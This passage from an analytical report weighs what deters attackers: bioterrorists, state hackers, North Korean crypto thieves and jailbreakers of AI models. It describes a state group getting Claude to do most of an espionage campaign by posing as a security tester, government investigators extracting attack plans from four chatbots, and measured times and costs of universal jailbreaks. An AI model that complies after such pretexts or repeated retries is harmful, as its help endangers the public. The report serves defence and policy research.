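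The motive is uncertain too. Investigators suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine he had worked on. Some of the letters named the disease or told the reader to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the one person known to have had the skill may not have wanted mass casualties. Binder finds that sophisticated biological efforts are extremely rare and limited to criminal cases involving insiders.

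### Five explanations and what each predicts

Technical difficulty is the explanation that fits Aum best. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum already had the will and the money, so a group like it would probably kill many more people if the difficulty fell. Even a small chance of success matters when an attacker keeps trying. At 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 65%.

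But difficulty alone cannot explain the record of incidents. Biology became much cheaper and easier to learn after the 1990s, yet Binder reports that incidents have generally declined since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. Perhaps the hardest steps did not become easier, better policing offset the gains in access, or few groups were interested.

Attackers may prefer methods they can rely on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man cares only about how many people he kills. A shooting has an 80% chance of success and would kill ten people, so he expects eight deaths. A biological attack would kill 1,000 but has only a one in 500 chance of success, so he expects two. If the chance rises to one in 200, he expects five and still chooses the shooting. At one in 100, he expects ten and switches. On this account, biological attacks could become much easier without any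 visible change in what attackers do, and a small further change could then alter many of their decisions at once.

Attackers who fear exposure also have reason to prefer quick methods. If an attacker has a 3% chance of being discovered each month, his chance of discovery is about 52% over a two-year project but only 17% over a six-month one. Anything that shortened the work would therefore reduce his risk of discovery as well as his costs.

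Aum's efforts to avoid detection also made its weapons worse. It avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, presumably because the police could have traced an order. To keep the work secret, its leaders did most of the key tasks themselves, which excluded people with better skills. A group that needed fewer skilled helpers would lose less through secrecy.

Moral or strategic restraint would last even if the weapons became easy to make. A group that needs public support may avoid a weapon that would disgust its supporters or bring an overwhelming response. Danzig and colleagues found no evident resistance among Aum's leaders to moving from ordinary weapons to poisons and germs. Yet shortly before the sarin attack on the subway, one member sent to spray the toxin in a station chose not to load the sprayers, and a lone attacker has no accomplice who might refuse in this way.

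Finally, attacks may be rare because hardly anyone has both the skill and the intent. In a hypothetical world of five billion adults, if one in a million wants to kill on this scale and one in 10,000 could make the weapon, then 5,000 people have the intent and 500,000 have the skill. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.5. If one adult in 100 had the skill, that number would rise to 50 without any change in people's intentions. This is why some people worry about AI models that could supply the missing skill.

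The two traits may be related. People with years of training have a career to lose, and their laboratory colleagues might notice something wrong. An organisation can bring together people who each have one of the traits, but Aum found this hard. It recruited many young scientists and engineers but few biologists, and Russian chemical weapons engineers turned it down.

Few people have both the skill to use these weapons and the wish to kill many people. This explanation fits Aum Shinrikyo, which had the intent but not enough skill, and the sender of the anthrax letters, who had the skill but perhaps no wish for mass killing. A preference for reliable methods better explains the choices of lone attackers, since most of them seem never to have tried biological or chemical weapons. Neither explanation implies that these attackers would refuse such a weapon if it were easier to use. Only moral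 or strategic restraint would imply that, and the evidence for such restraint is weakest among people who want the most deaths.

### Attempts that nobody noticed

The record leaves out attempts that nobody discovered. When Aum sprayed anthrax from a rooftop in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. If the cult had disbanded that year, its biological programme might still be unknown.

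Even a successful biological attack can look like a natural outbreak. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella to keep voters away from a local election, making 751 people ill. Health officials at first blamed restaurant workers. Investigators established the real cause only about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused some of his followers.

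Unrecorded failures make biological and chemical weapons look more effective than they are, though unrecorded successes would have the opposite effect. Unrecorded failures are probably more common, since an attack that killed hundreds of people would be hard to miss. They also mean that more people may have been willing to try these weapons than the databases show.

Even if no cases are missing, 28 biological attacks and attempts are too few to establish how dangerous the next one would be. None is known to have killed large numbers of people. If each had a 10% chance of doing so, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 28 would do so. Aum made several of the 28 and repeated many of the same mistakes, so the cases are not independent and the real uncertainty is greater. According to Binder, every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used a toxin, so the data also include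 no recent attempt to spread a disease.

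## State-sponsored attackers and the costs they do care about

Aum Shinrikyo had money but could not turn it into enough skill. Governments usually have both. A state that breaks into a foreign network wants intelligence, leverage or a military advantage. Its budget doesn't depend on the result, so a higher price per attack seldom stops it. But states still choose cheaper methods when those are good enough, and they sometimes hold back, so they evidently care about some costs.

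### What a secret flaw costs

Brokers who buy zero-days and resell them to governments and companies advertise what they will pay. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* collected several price lists in early 2026, including one from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. The offers from Operation Zero, a Russian broker, date from 2023, when SecurityWeek and Paganini's *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* reported them.

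| Target | Highest offer | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone or Android phone, complete attack | $20 million | Operation Zero |
| iPhone, without any action by the victim | $7 million | Crowdfense |
| Android phone, without any action by the victim | $5 million | Crowdfense |
| Chrome browser, after one click | $3 million | Crowdfense |
| SonicWall or FortiGate firewall | $200,000 | Operation Zero |
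| Microsoft Word | $150,000 | Operation Zero |

These are advertised prices, and nobody outside the trade knows how often brokers pay them in full, but they far exceed what software makers offer. ForkLog reports that Google paid a total of about $17 million in 2025 to people who reported flaws to it, less than Operation Zero's top offer for a single attack.

Even a $7 million exploit can be cheap for a government. If an agency uses it in 20 operations, the exploit costs $350,000 per operation, which matters little when the intelligence is worth tens of millions.

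In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google researchers Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days used in attacks in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They could link 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. Commercial spyware companies or their customers definitely or probably used 18 (43% of the 42), state espionage groups used 15 (36%) and financially motivated groups used nine. This was the first year Google attributed more zero-days to spyware companies than to state groups. The lead is 15 to 12 if only firm attributions count, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. Governments are the main customers for commercial spyware, so their real share is larger than 36%.

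### Why states still use old flaws

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, studied 352 campaigns by 86 hacking groups between 2008 and January 2020. Most of the groups had links to states, though some, such as FIN8, were criminal. In 190 campaigns, public reports mentioned no software flaw, and the attackers often relied on deceptive emails. Of the other 162, 119 exploited only flaws that were already public. Just 43 campaigns, or 12% of the total, are known to have used a flaw that was not yet public.

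The true share is probably higher, because the data come from published reports and attacks that use a secret flaw are harder to notice. But even if the share were twice as high, most campaigns would still not have used such a flaw.

A secret exploit loses its value once defenders discover it, so the cost of each use depends on the risk of discovery. If an exploit costs C and each use has a chance x of exposing it, it lasts for 1/x uses on average, and each use costs about C · x. For a $5 million exploit with a 10% risk, that is $500,000. Suppose a public exploit works half the time and the secret one works 80% of the time. Against a target worth $1 million, the secret exploit adds only $300,000 in expected value, less than it costs to use, so the agency should use the public one. Against a target worth $10 million, the secret exploit adds $3 million, so the agency should use it.

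Better detection therefore raises the cost of every secret attack, including those the defender misses. In this example, increasing the risk of exposure from 2% to 10% would raise the cost per use fivefold.

States also seem to use their zero-days where exposure is least likely. Just over half of the state groups' zero-day attacks in Google's data involved security appliances and devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and routers. Most edge devices cannot run the software that companies use to detect intruders, and brokers offer far less for firewall flaws than for phone flaws.

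Sharing exploits spreads their cost further. Charrier and colleagues think Chinese groups that used to guard their exploits now share them with one another more quickly. Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* describes a set of iPhone exploits that several spyware companies and suspected state groups used in separate campaigns against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Old flaws and shared tools, including public ones that criminals reuse, also make it harder to tell which government is responsible for an attack.

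Because states use so many known flaws, software updates can stop some of their attacks. Di Tizio and colleagues estimate that a company that immediately installed updates for five common programs would still have been vulnerable to 14–33% of the campaigns against those programs. Waiting a month multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about five, and waiting three months by about nine. The calculation assumes that attackers use only the flaws they used in the past. An agency that found a flaw repaired could send a deceptive email instead, so the estimate measures how well updates block particular attacks, not how often a state gives up on a target.

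A state cannot quickly replace skilled staff by spending more money. North Korea has thousands of hackers, yet The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* reports that its best unit, TraderTraitor, may have only about a dozen members. Specialised training for students takes three to five years, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026). A failed operation can waste months of these specialists' time even if it costs little money.

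### Exposure, indictments and sanctions

Governments try to deter state hackers by publishing details of their methods, charging individuals with crimes, imposing sanctions or retaliating. Publishing the methods has the most direct effect, because the hackers have to replace tools and addresses that defenders can now recognise. Retaliation risks escalation and requires confidence about who was responsible, which is why states value deniability.

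An indictment rarely leads to a trial if the hacker stays in their home country. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has appeared in court. The officers lost the freedom to travel safely, but this did little harm to the government that gave them their orders. The charges may have mattered more as a warning of sanctions. MIT Technology Review reported that John Carlin, then a senior US Justice Department official, compared the policy of indictments, sanctions and diplomacy to "a giant 'No trespassing' sign".

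Decipher's *Google* (2026) notes that many spyware companies operate unimpeded despite sanctions and publicity. One of them, Intellexa, came under US sanctions in 2024, but according to Charrier and colleagues it was still delivering highly capable spyware to wealthy customers in late 2025. It may have lost other customers, so this does not prove that sanctions had no effect.

### The agreement between the United States and China

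The best-documented case of apparent restraint concerns commercial spying. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not rule out ordinary espionage against governments.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) traced intrusions by 72 groups that the security company believed were based in China. According to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, the company counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Nearly half of the fall had therefore happened by July 2015, two months before the agreement. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014 and thought a further drop just before Xi's visit might have been an attempt to avoid embarrassing him.

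The timing fits the May 2014 indictments better than it fits the agreement. But Xi was also bringing the military's hacking under central control, and a series of revelations from 2013 had made Chinese spying prominent in American politics. FireEye credited all of these together. One of its analysts told FCW that China was "recalculating" its use of espionage rather than "packing up and going home".

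Some people doubted that China had changed its behaviour as much as the figures suggested. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Chinese hackers might have become harder to detect or moved to other targets. It cited a report by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. A move to other targets would be displacement, a poor result for the world as a whole even if American companies benefited. A sceptic quoted by The Christian Science Monitor considered the sample too small to show a trend. A US official told Fortune (2016) that the government was not yet ready to say China was fully complying.

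MIT Technology Review reported another explanation, that stealing trade secrets for companies may never have been a priority for China's central government. If so, Xi gave up something he did not greatly value to avoid a quarrel over sanctions, and his promise would be weak evidence of whether China could be deterred from spying it cared about.

The restraint did not last. In December 2018 the United States charged two men who it said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, accusing their group of stealing from more than 45 technology companies. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to protect. In 2025, Charrier and colleagues report, hackers linked to Chinese espionage targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code, which could help them find new flaws in the companies' products. Intellectual property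 is therefore still a target, though stealing it to prepare further espionage is not clearly the commercial theft that the agreement covered.

### Entanglement and norms

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye added entanglement and norms to punishment and denial as reasons a state might hold back from an attack. Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker, because the two countries depend on each other. An attack that breaks a norm damages the attacker's reputation, which can weaken its influence abroad.

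Entanglement adds a term to the decision rule. If L is what the attacker loses when its own attack succeeds, it should go ahead when:

p · (V − L) − c − q · F > u

If a state values the disruption of a rival's banks at 100, but the resulting financial crisis would cost its own economy 120, it should leave the banks alone even if nobody could trace the attack. Deterrence by punishment, by contrast, depends on q, the chance that someone identifies the attacker. Deterrence by norms usually depends on q too, since a state can hardly lose its reputation over an attack that nobody connects with it.

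Quietly copying a trade secret does little harm to the thief's economy, so entanglement alone would not have restrained China in 2015. The threat of sanctions added potential harm by putting trade at risk. The norm against such theft spread at first. China made a similar agreement with Britain a month later, and the G20 countries, including Russia, accepted the norm in November 2015. But later events suggest that a norm gives little protection once relations deteriorate.

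Both mechanisms should have least effect on a country with few trade links and little reputation to lose.

### North Korea

North Korea fits that description and, unlike other states, steals mainly for revenue. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to the country. These include the theft of $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the largest cryptocurrency theft until then. On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.4 billion from Binance, another exchange, most of it within 20 minutes. The FBI blames the North Korean group TraderTraitor for both thefts. The Korea Times puts the Binance theft at 22% of North Korea's gross domestic product in 2025.

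North Korea's hackers make few attempts and prepare them carefully. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* describes two thefts in April 2026, from the trading platform Drift and from KelpDAO, another cryptocurrency service. The two thefts made up 3% of the year's incidents up to then but 76% of the losses. Before the Drift theft, people acting for North Korea spent months meeting the company's employees in person.

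These methods don't need expensive exploits. Google attributed no zero-days to North Korea in 2025, down from five in 2024, yet Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* reports that the country stole a record amount that year. The Binance theft apparently began with an engineer's compromised laptop. Higher zero-day prices would have made little difference to thieves who can trick an employee instead.

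North Korea wants money, so cutting off its payments might work as it did on the software sellers who lost their banks. Companies that issue or control some cryptocurrencies can freeze them. Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти* reports figures for Binance and Bybit from Elliptic, another tracing company. The KelpDAO figures come from TRM Labs.

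| Theft | Amount stolen | Share frozen | Left with the thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.46 billion | About 3% | About $1.4 billion |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | About 26% | About $217 million |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.43 billion | 44% | About $3.6 billion |

More than half of the Binance loot was in stablecoins, which are tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar and whose issuers can freeze them. The hackers swapped about $786 million of these before the issuers acted. Most of what they still hold is Bitcoin and Ether, which no issuer can freeze.

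Freezing almost half of the money would have ruined RX-Promotion, the online pharmacy programme that kept 16% of its revenue as profit, but North Korea's profit margin is much higher. If a theft on the scale of KelpDAO cost $20 million to carry out (an invented and probably high figure), defenders would have to freeze 93% of the proceeds to make it unprofitable. For Binance, the share would be 99.7%.

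North Korea also has poor alternatives to theft. Sanctions have closed off most of its lawful trade, which makes theft more attractive by lowering u, the value of its next-best option. It also has little to lose from further sanctions. The software sellers gave up partly because they could earn money in other ways, but a dozen trained hackers in Pyongyang will presumably keep stealing as long as their government tells them to.

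When defenders block one route, the hackers use another. After the freeze at KelpDAO, they quickly moved about $175 million, mostly through THORChain, a cryptocurrency-swapping service that does not block anyone. They can also wait to sell what they steal. The Ether stolen from Drift had not moved when TRM Labs described the theft, and the company expected the thieves to take months or years to sell it.

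The people who turn the stolen funds into cash may be easier to deter. TRM Labs says Chinese intermediaries handle almost all of the later laundering for TraderTraitor. A team set up by the United States, South Korea and Japan to monitor sanctions found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks and brokers in at least six countries, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. These middlemen work for a fee and many have lawful business to protect, so the pressure that worked on spammers' banks could work on them. Even then, they would probably charge more. If brokers took 40% instead of 10%, North Korea would have less to spend on weapons but would still profit from stealing.

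It is too early to know how much of the Binance money will reach North Korea. Elliptic thought the thieves had turned little of it into cash by 9 November and expected the conversion to take months. Frozen money also does not return to its owner automatically. Binance had recovered $28 million by early December, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026).

### State hackers and AI models

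AI models can reduce state groups' need for skilled labour, which is hard to replace. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that the group was using its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. The group got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the work, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

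Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and gave its findings to the authorities. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that the company also built new filters to detect similar activity.

A new account costs a state almost nothing. The ban's other effects did more harm. The group lost a working system, its targets learned of the attack, and it now has to disguise the same behaviour from better filters. Replacing the model with people would also be expensive. If Claude saved 80–90% of the labour, the group would need five to ten times as many staff to do the same work by hand. That is an upper limit, because the share of tasks a model performs may not match the share of hours it saves.

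After a ban, the group could open accounts through a front company, switch to another developer's model or run an open-weight model on its own computers instead of going back to working by hand. If the substitute did 60% of the work, people would have to do 40% instead of 10–20%, so the group would need two to four times as many staff as with Claude. How much a ban sets back a state therefore depends mainly on how much worse the next-best model is, and the setback shrinks as that model improves.

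Evidence about other state groups is thinner. Bloomberg Government's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that TRM Labs believes North Korean hackers used AI to choose targets and design exploits for the thefts of April 2026. TRM Labs inferred this from how sophisticated the attacks were. Elliptic considered whether AI explained how fast the Binance money moved, about one transaction every ten seconds, and concluded that the evidence pointed to ordinary automation.

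Google's researchers expected attackers to use AI in 2026 to find flaws and write exploits faster. Anthropic published a broader report, *Countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, links the report to 37 separately labelled groups, which may not all be states. Some of the increase since GTG-1002 may reflect closer monitoring.

Monitoring threatens a state's deniability as well as its access to the model. A group that uses an American company's model gives that company a record of its targets and methods, which can help investigators identify the group. GTG-1002 accepted that risk, but a more cautious agency could keep its work private by using an open-weight model, even a less capable one.

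## What it costs to get past an AI model's safeguards

A state usually has the resources to get past an AI model's safeguards, but a fraudster or a hobbyist may not. Testers have measured the time, money and skill this takes, and the times they report range from ten minutes to thousands of hours. The figures are hard to compare because the testers attacked different models, had different skills and defined success differently.

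### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Expert testers found a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in both. Finding it took ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

The tester needed ten minutes for the first model because they only had to find and exploit a weakness that was already public. The second model took seven hours because the tester had to discover a new method.

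In 2026 the institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports. This jailbreak covered malicious cyber requests, which developers usually guard against less heavily than biology requests, so the shorter time doesn't mean safeguards had become weaker. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

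By the time it published its report, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Its testers are specialists, and it expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours, though it did not measure how much longer.

### What the bounties found

Bounties and public contests show what a wider range of people can do. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make a protected version of Claude answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But this version refused many harmless requests, so few customers would have wanted it.

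In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to get past an improved version of its safeguards and make a model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, but only one did so with a clearly universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

Participants spent 3,700 hours in total, or 925 hours for each person who finished, and produced one clear universal jailbreak. The winner spent far less time, at most the 168 hours in a week. But only about 1% of participants finished, so someone who doesn't know how good he is has to allow for failure. Participants also risked little by failing, whereas someone actually misusing a model could lose his account.

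OpenAI's $25,000 prize for a biological jailbreak is what the company would pay to learn of a weakness, but finding one may cost much more or much less. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost $700,000, or 28 times the prize. An attacker needs only one weakness, so doesn't have to pay for the broad search a developer runs to try to find them all.

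### The price of an automated search

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated what an automated search for jailbreaks would cost an attacker. They assembled 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. In June and July 2026, they tried these on leading models with questions about cyberattacks, explosives and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 questions in any one field.

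| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and about 2%.

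An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but he has to find it and confirm that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which in simplified form is:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

In an invented example, an attacker who tries 100 combinations, with an average of 30 attempts each at 5 cents per attempt, spends $150. Outside biology, the researchers estimated the cost at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. A less efficient search would cost up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini.

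These figures cover the fees for using the model but not the work of building the search tools. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that they are not market prices. The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is an average for jailbreaks that worked in at least one field, and none of them was universal in biology. The announcement therefore overstates the result when it says $58 was enough to extract harmful information from the model in every field.

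In biology, the estimated cost was above $14,200 for all four models. This is only a lower bound, set by the limit of the test, because nobody found a working jailbreak. If one combination in 333 were universal, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000. Someone searching at random would therefore probably have to try more than 300 combinations to find one, if one existed. A skilled person might spend much less. Seven hours of expert work costs $700 at an assumed wage of $100 an hour.

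The test may also have missed jailbreaks in biology. Timm and colleagues used automated judges to decide whether an answer was harmful, then had people check a sample of 600. The judges missed a third of the successful biology answers, compared with 11% of the cyber ones. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology question would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count. Ten of the expert's combinations still reached that threshold on the older Grok 4.3, but the prices may overstate the gap between biology and the other fields.

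A single automated judge also tends to report too many successes, so in a test of two Anthropic models, Franco (2026) counted an attack as successful only if at least two of three judge models agreed.

### Half a day for government investigators

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that investigators needed less than 12 hours to get information for planning an attack from each model. They asked two of the models about a bombing and the other two about an attack on the electrical grid. The models' safeguards refused requests, deleted information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

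GAO's 12 hours and the UK institute's seven measure different things, because GAO wanted a usable plan for one attack and did not need a universal jailbreak. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the models.

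GAO consulted experts and visited sites, and judged the plans largely viable, though for safety the investigators did not test every instruction. The plans also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* describes inaccurate maps and a proposed attack date when no event was scheduled.

Much of the investigators' effort went into requests that failed. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* cites one company's breakdown of more than 300 prompts, in which about a third received harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were steered towards something safer. The refusals did not stop the investigators, who kept trying for half a day and got what they wanted.

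A user with a free or foreign account might have had more trouble. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that it treats those accounts as riskier than paid American ones, which the investigators used. OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. No outsider verified this result, and replaying old requests is an easier test than facing an investigator who changes his approach after each refusal.

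### Why the figures disagree

A model that withstands an automated search for jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to a patient human expert. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, but Timm and colleagues tried all 1,500 of their combinations on the same model and found none. Their test left out methods that adapt to the model's replies, which they consider powerful but expensive, whereas a human expert can adapt. OpenAI may also have fixed some weaknesses between the two tests.

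How reliable a jailbreak needs to be depends on the project. An attacker with one question needs it to work once. For an attacker with ten questions, a jailbreak that works half the time has about a 0.1% chance of getting all ten answers on the first try, while one that works 95% of the time has about a 60% chance. The attacker can retry failed requests, but each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice.

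How hard it is to get past a model's safeguards depends on the subject, because developers protect some subjects more than others. The UK AI Security Institute notes that some monitoring systems cover only one kind of misuse, and that developers can block a subject more easily if it has few harmless uses. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks among the expert's combinations fell from ten to zero in biology, but stayed about the same or rose in the other fields.

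A newer or more capable model is not necessarily harder to break. In data from a public competition, the institute found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into safeguards.

Testers also disagree about what counts as a successful answer. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. Answers that look harmful can be useless, and a biotechnology researcher suspected this of the ones NBC News obtained. However, the UK institute found that its universal jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Timm and colleagues cite earlier research in which jailbreaks made models less capable, and newer work in which this effect disappeared as models improved.

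### Costs beside budgets

The costs in this table come from the tests above, although the dollar range is a modelled estimate. The budgets are assumptions, and the answers are inferences from them.

| Attacker | Assumed budget | $102–$581 in fees for a weakly protected model | Six to seven hours or more of expert work | 3,700 hours of public effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | $1,000, which he has to earn back | Affordable if he can reuse the jailbreak | Possible, but takes most of his budget | Too expensive |
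| Hobbyist | 100 free hours a year and a few hundred dollars | Affordable, at least for the cheapest | Affordable if he has the skill | Too much for one person |
| Group like Aum Shinrikyo | Five years and $10 million | Affordable | Affordable if it can find an expert | Affordable |
| State | Tens of millions of dollars and its own specialists | Affordable | Affordable | Affordable |

Six or seven hours of expert work at $100 an hour costs $600 to $700, while 3,700 hours of less skilled work at $20 an hour costs $74,000. Even the higher sum is less than 1% of the assumed budget for a group like Aum. But Aum had trouble acquiring skills despite its money, and a secretive group might find it just as hard to recruit someone who can get past a well-protected model's safeguards.

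The table assumes that an attacker has to find a weakness only once. If the developer repaired the weakness every month and finding a new one took seven hours, a two-year project would need 168 hours of expert work, at a cost of $16,800. The hours would exceed the hobbyist's free time for a year and the cost would ruin the fraudster, but a well-funded group could still afford it.

### Cheaper sources of the same help

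How much an attacker will pay to jailbreak a model also depends on what else he could use. Suppose a strong model's help would be worth $5,000 to a fraudster, and help from a weaker model without safeguards would be worth $4,800. Jailbreaking the strong model is then worth at most $200 to him, even if he could afford much more.

An attacker may be able to use another company's model instead. The high cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 hardly matters to someone with a question about explosives if Grok 4.5 would give a good enough answer for $164, the estimated cost in that field. Switching models looks harder in biology, since all four companies' models resisted the same search.

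Some requests do not need a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found that models answered some malicious requests directly, even in subjects that their safeguards were meant to cover. The Next Web reports that hundreds of ChatGPT users asked about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model. Experts who read some of the conversations considered the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts only after the users had received answers.

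Attackers can also use open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove permanently. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of their harmful test questions.

In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, citing outside data, estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. That delay could matter to a criminal competing with others, but a group prepared to work for years could wait for an open model to catch up. The estimate is for general performance, and the gap could be wider in biology if developers removed dangerous material from the training data. The institute describes early evidence that this can work, but says it is unclear how precisely.

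Attackers can also use books, websites and their own knowledge. GAO acknowledged that the information it obtained was not new, but said the models had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. As Anthropic objected, GAO did not test how long the same work would take without AI. Someone who already knows where to look might save little time by using a model, and would then have little reason to spend much on a jailbreak.

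The saving may be larger for a beginner in biology. The UK institute asked people without expertise to write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. The result concerns written plans, and many of these people might still have failed in the laboratory.

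## Which costs could deter mass-casualty misuse of AI

If a new cost makes 95 of 100 equally active spammers quit, people receive 95% less spam. For spam and fraud, knowing how the typical attacker responds is therefore usually enough. Mass-casualty misusers, who seek an AI model's help to kill or injure many people, are a harder problem because a single success could kill thousands. If a safeguard drives away 95 of 100 of them, the remaining danger comes from the other five, who are probably the most patient and capable. Nobody has measured how those few respond to a higher cost.

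### From hours of testing to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate how much harm a model's safeguards prevent. The number of hours testers need to get past the safeguards is not enough to work this out. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper's example is an argument that a hypothetical AI assistant and its safeguards together add less than a chosen amount of expected harm.

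The developer first pays testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. For each tester, this produces a curve of requests answered against hours spent. Testers can start with the easiest requests, search the internet and buy jailbreaks, so they should do at least as well as a real novice. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them and adds time to their score instead. The added time is based on how long a second team takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account.

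The next step is an "uplift model". Uplift is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful act, compared with their chance without it. The calculation needs seven inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts expected | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from each success | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | How long different attackers will keep trying | Experts on the threat |
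| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t, with no AI assistant | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of what the model can do |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per day | Experts, using tests of what the model can do |
| E(r) | Time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Testers |

The expected harm is then:

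R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over people who give up at different times. The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. (For the second of these, Clymer and colleagues print p_pre where they evidently mean p_none.) Safeguards enter through a delay:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_post is an attacker's chance of success with the protected assistant. He can still reach the same chance as without safeguards, but it takes him longer, and he may lose patience first.

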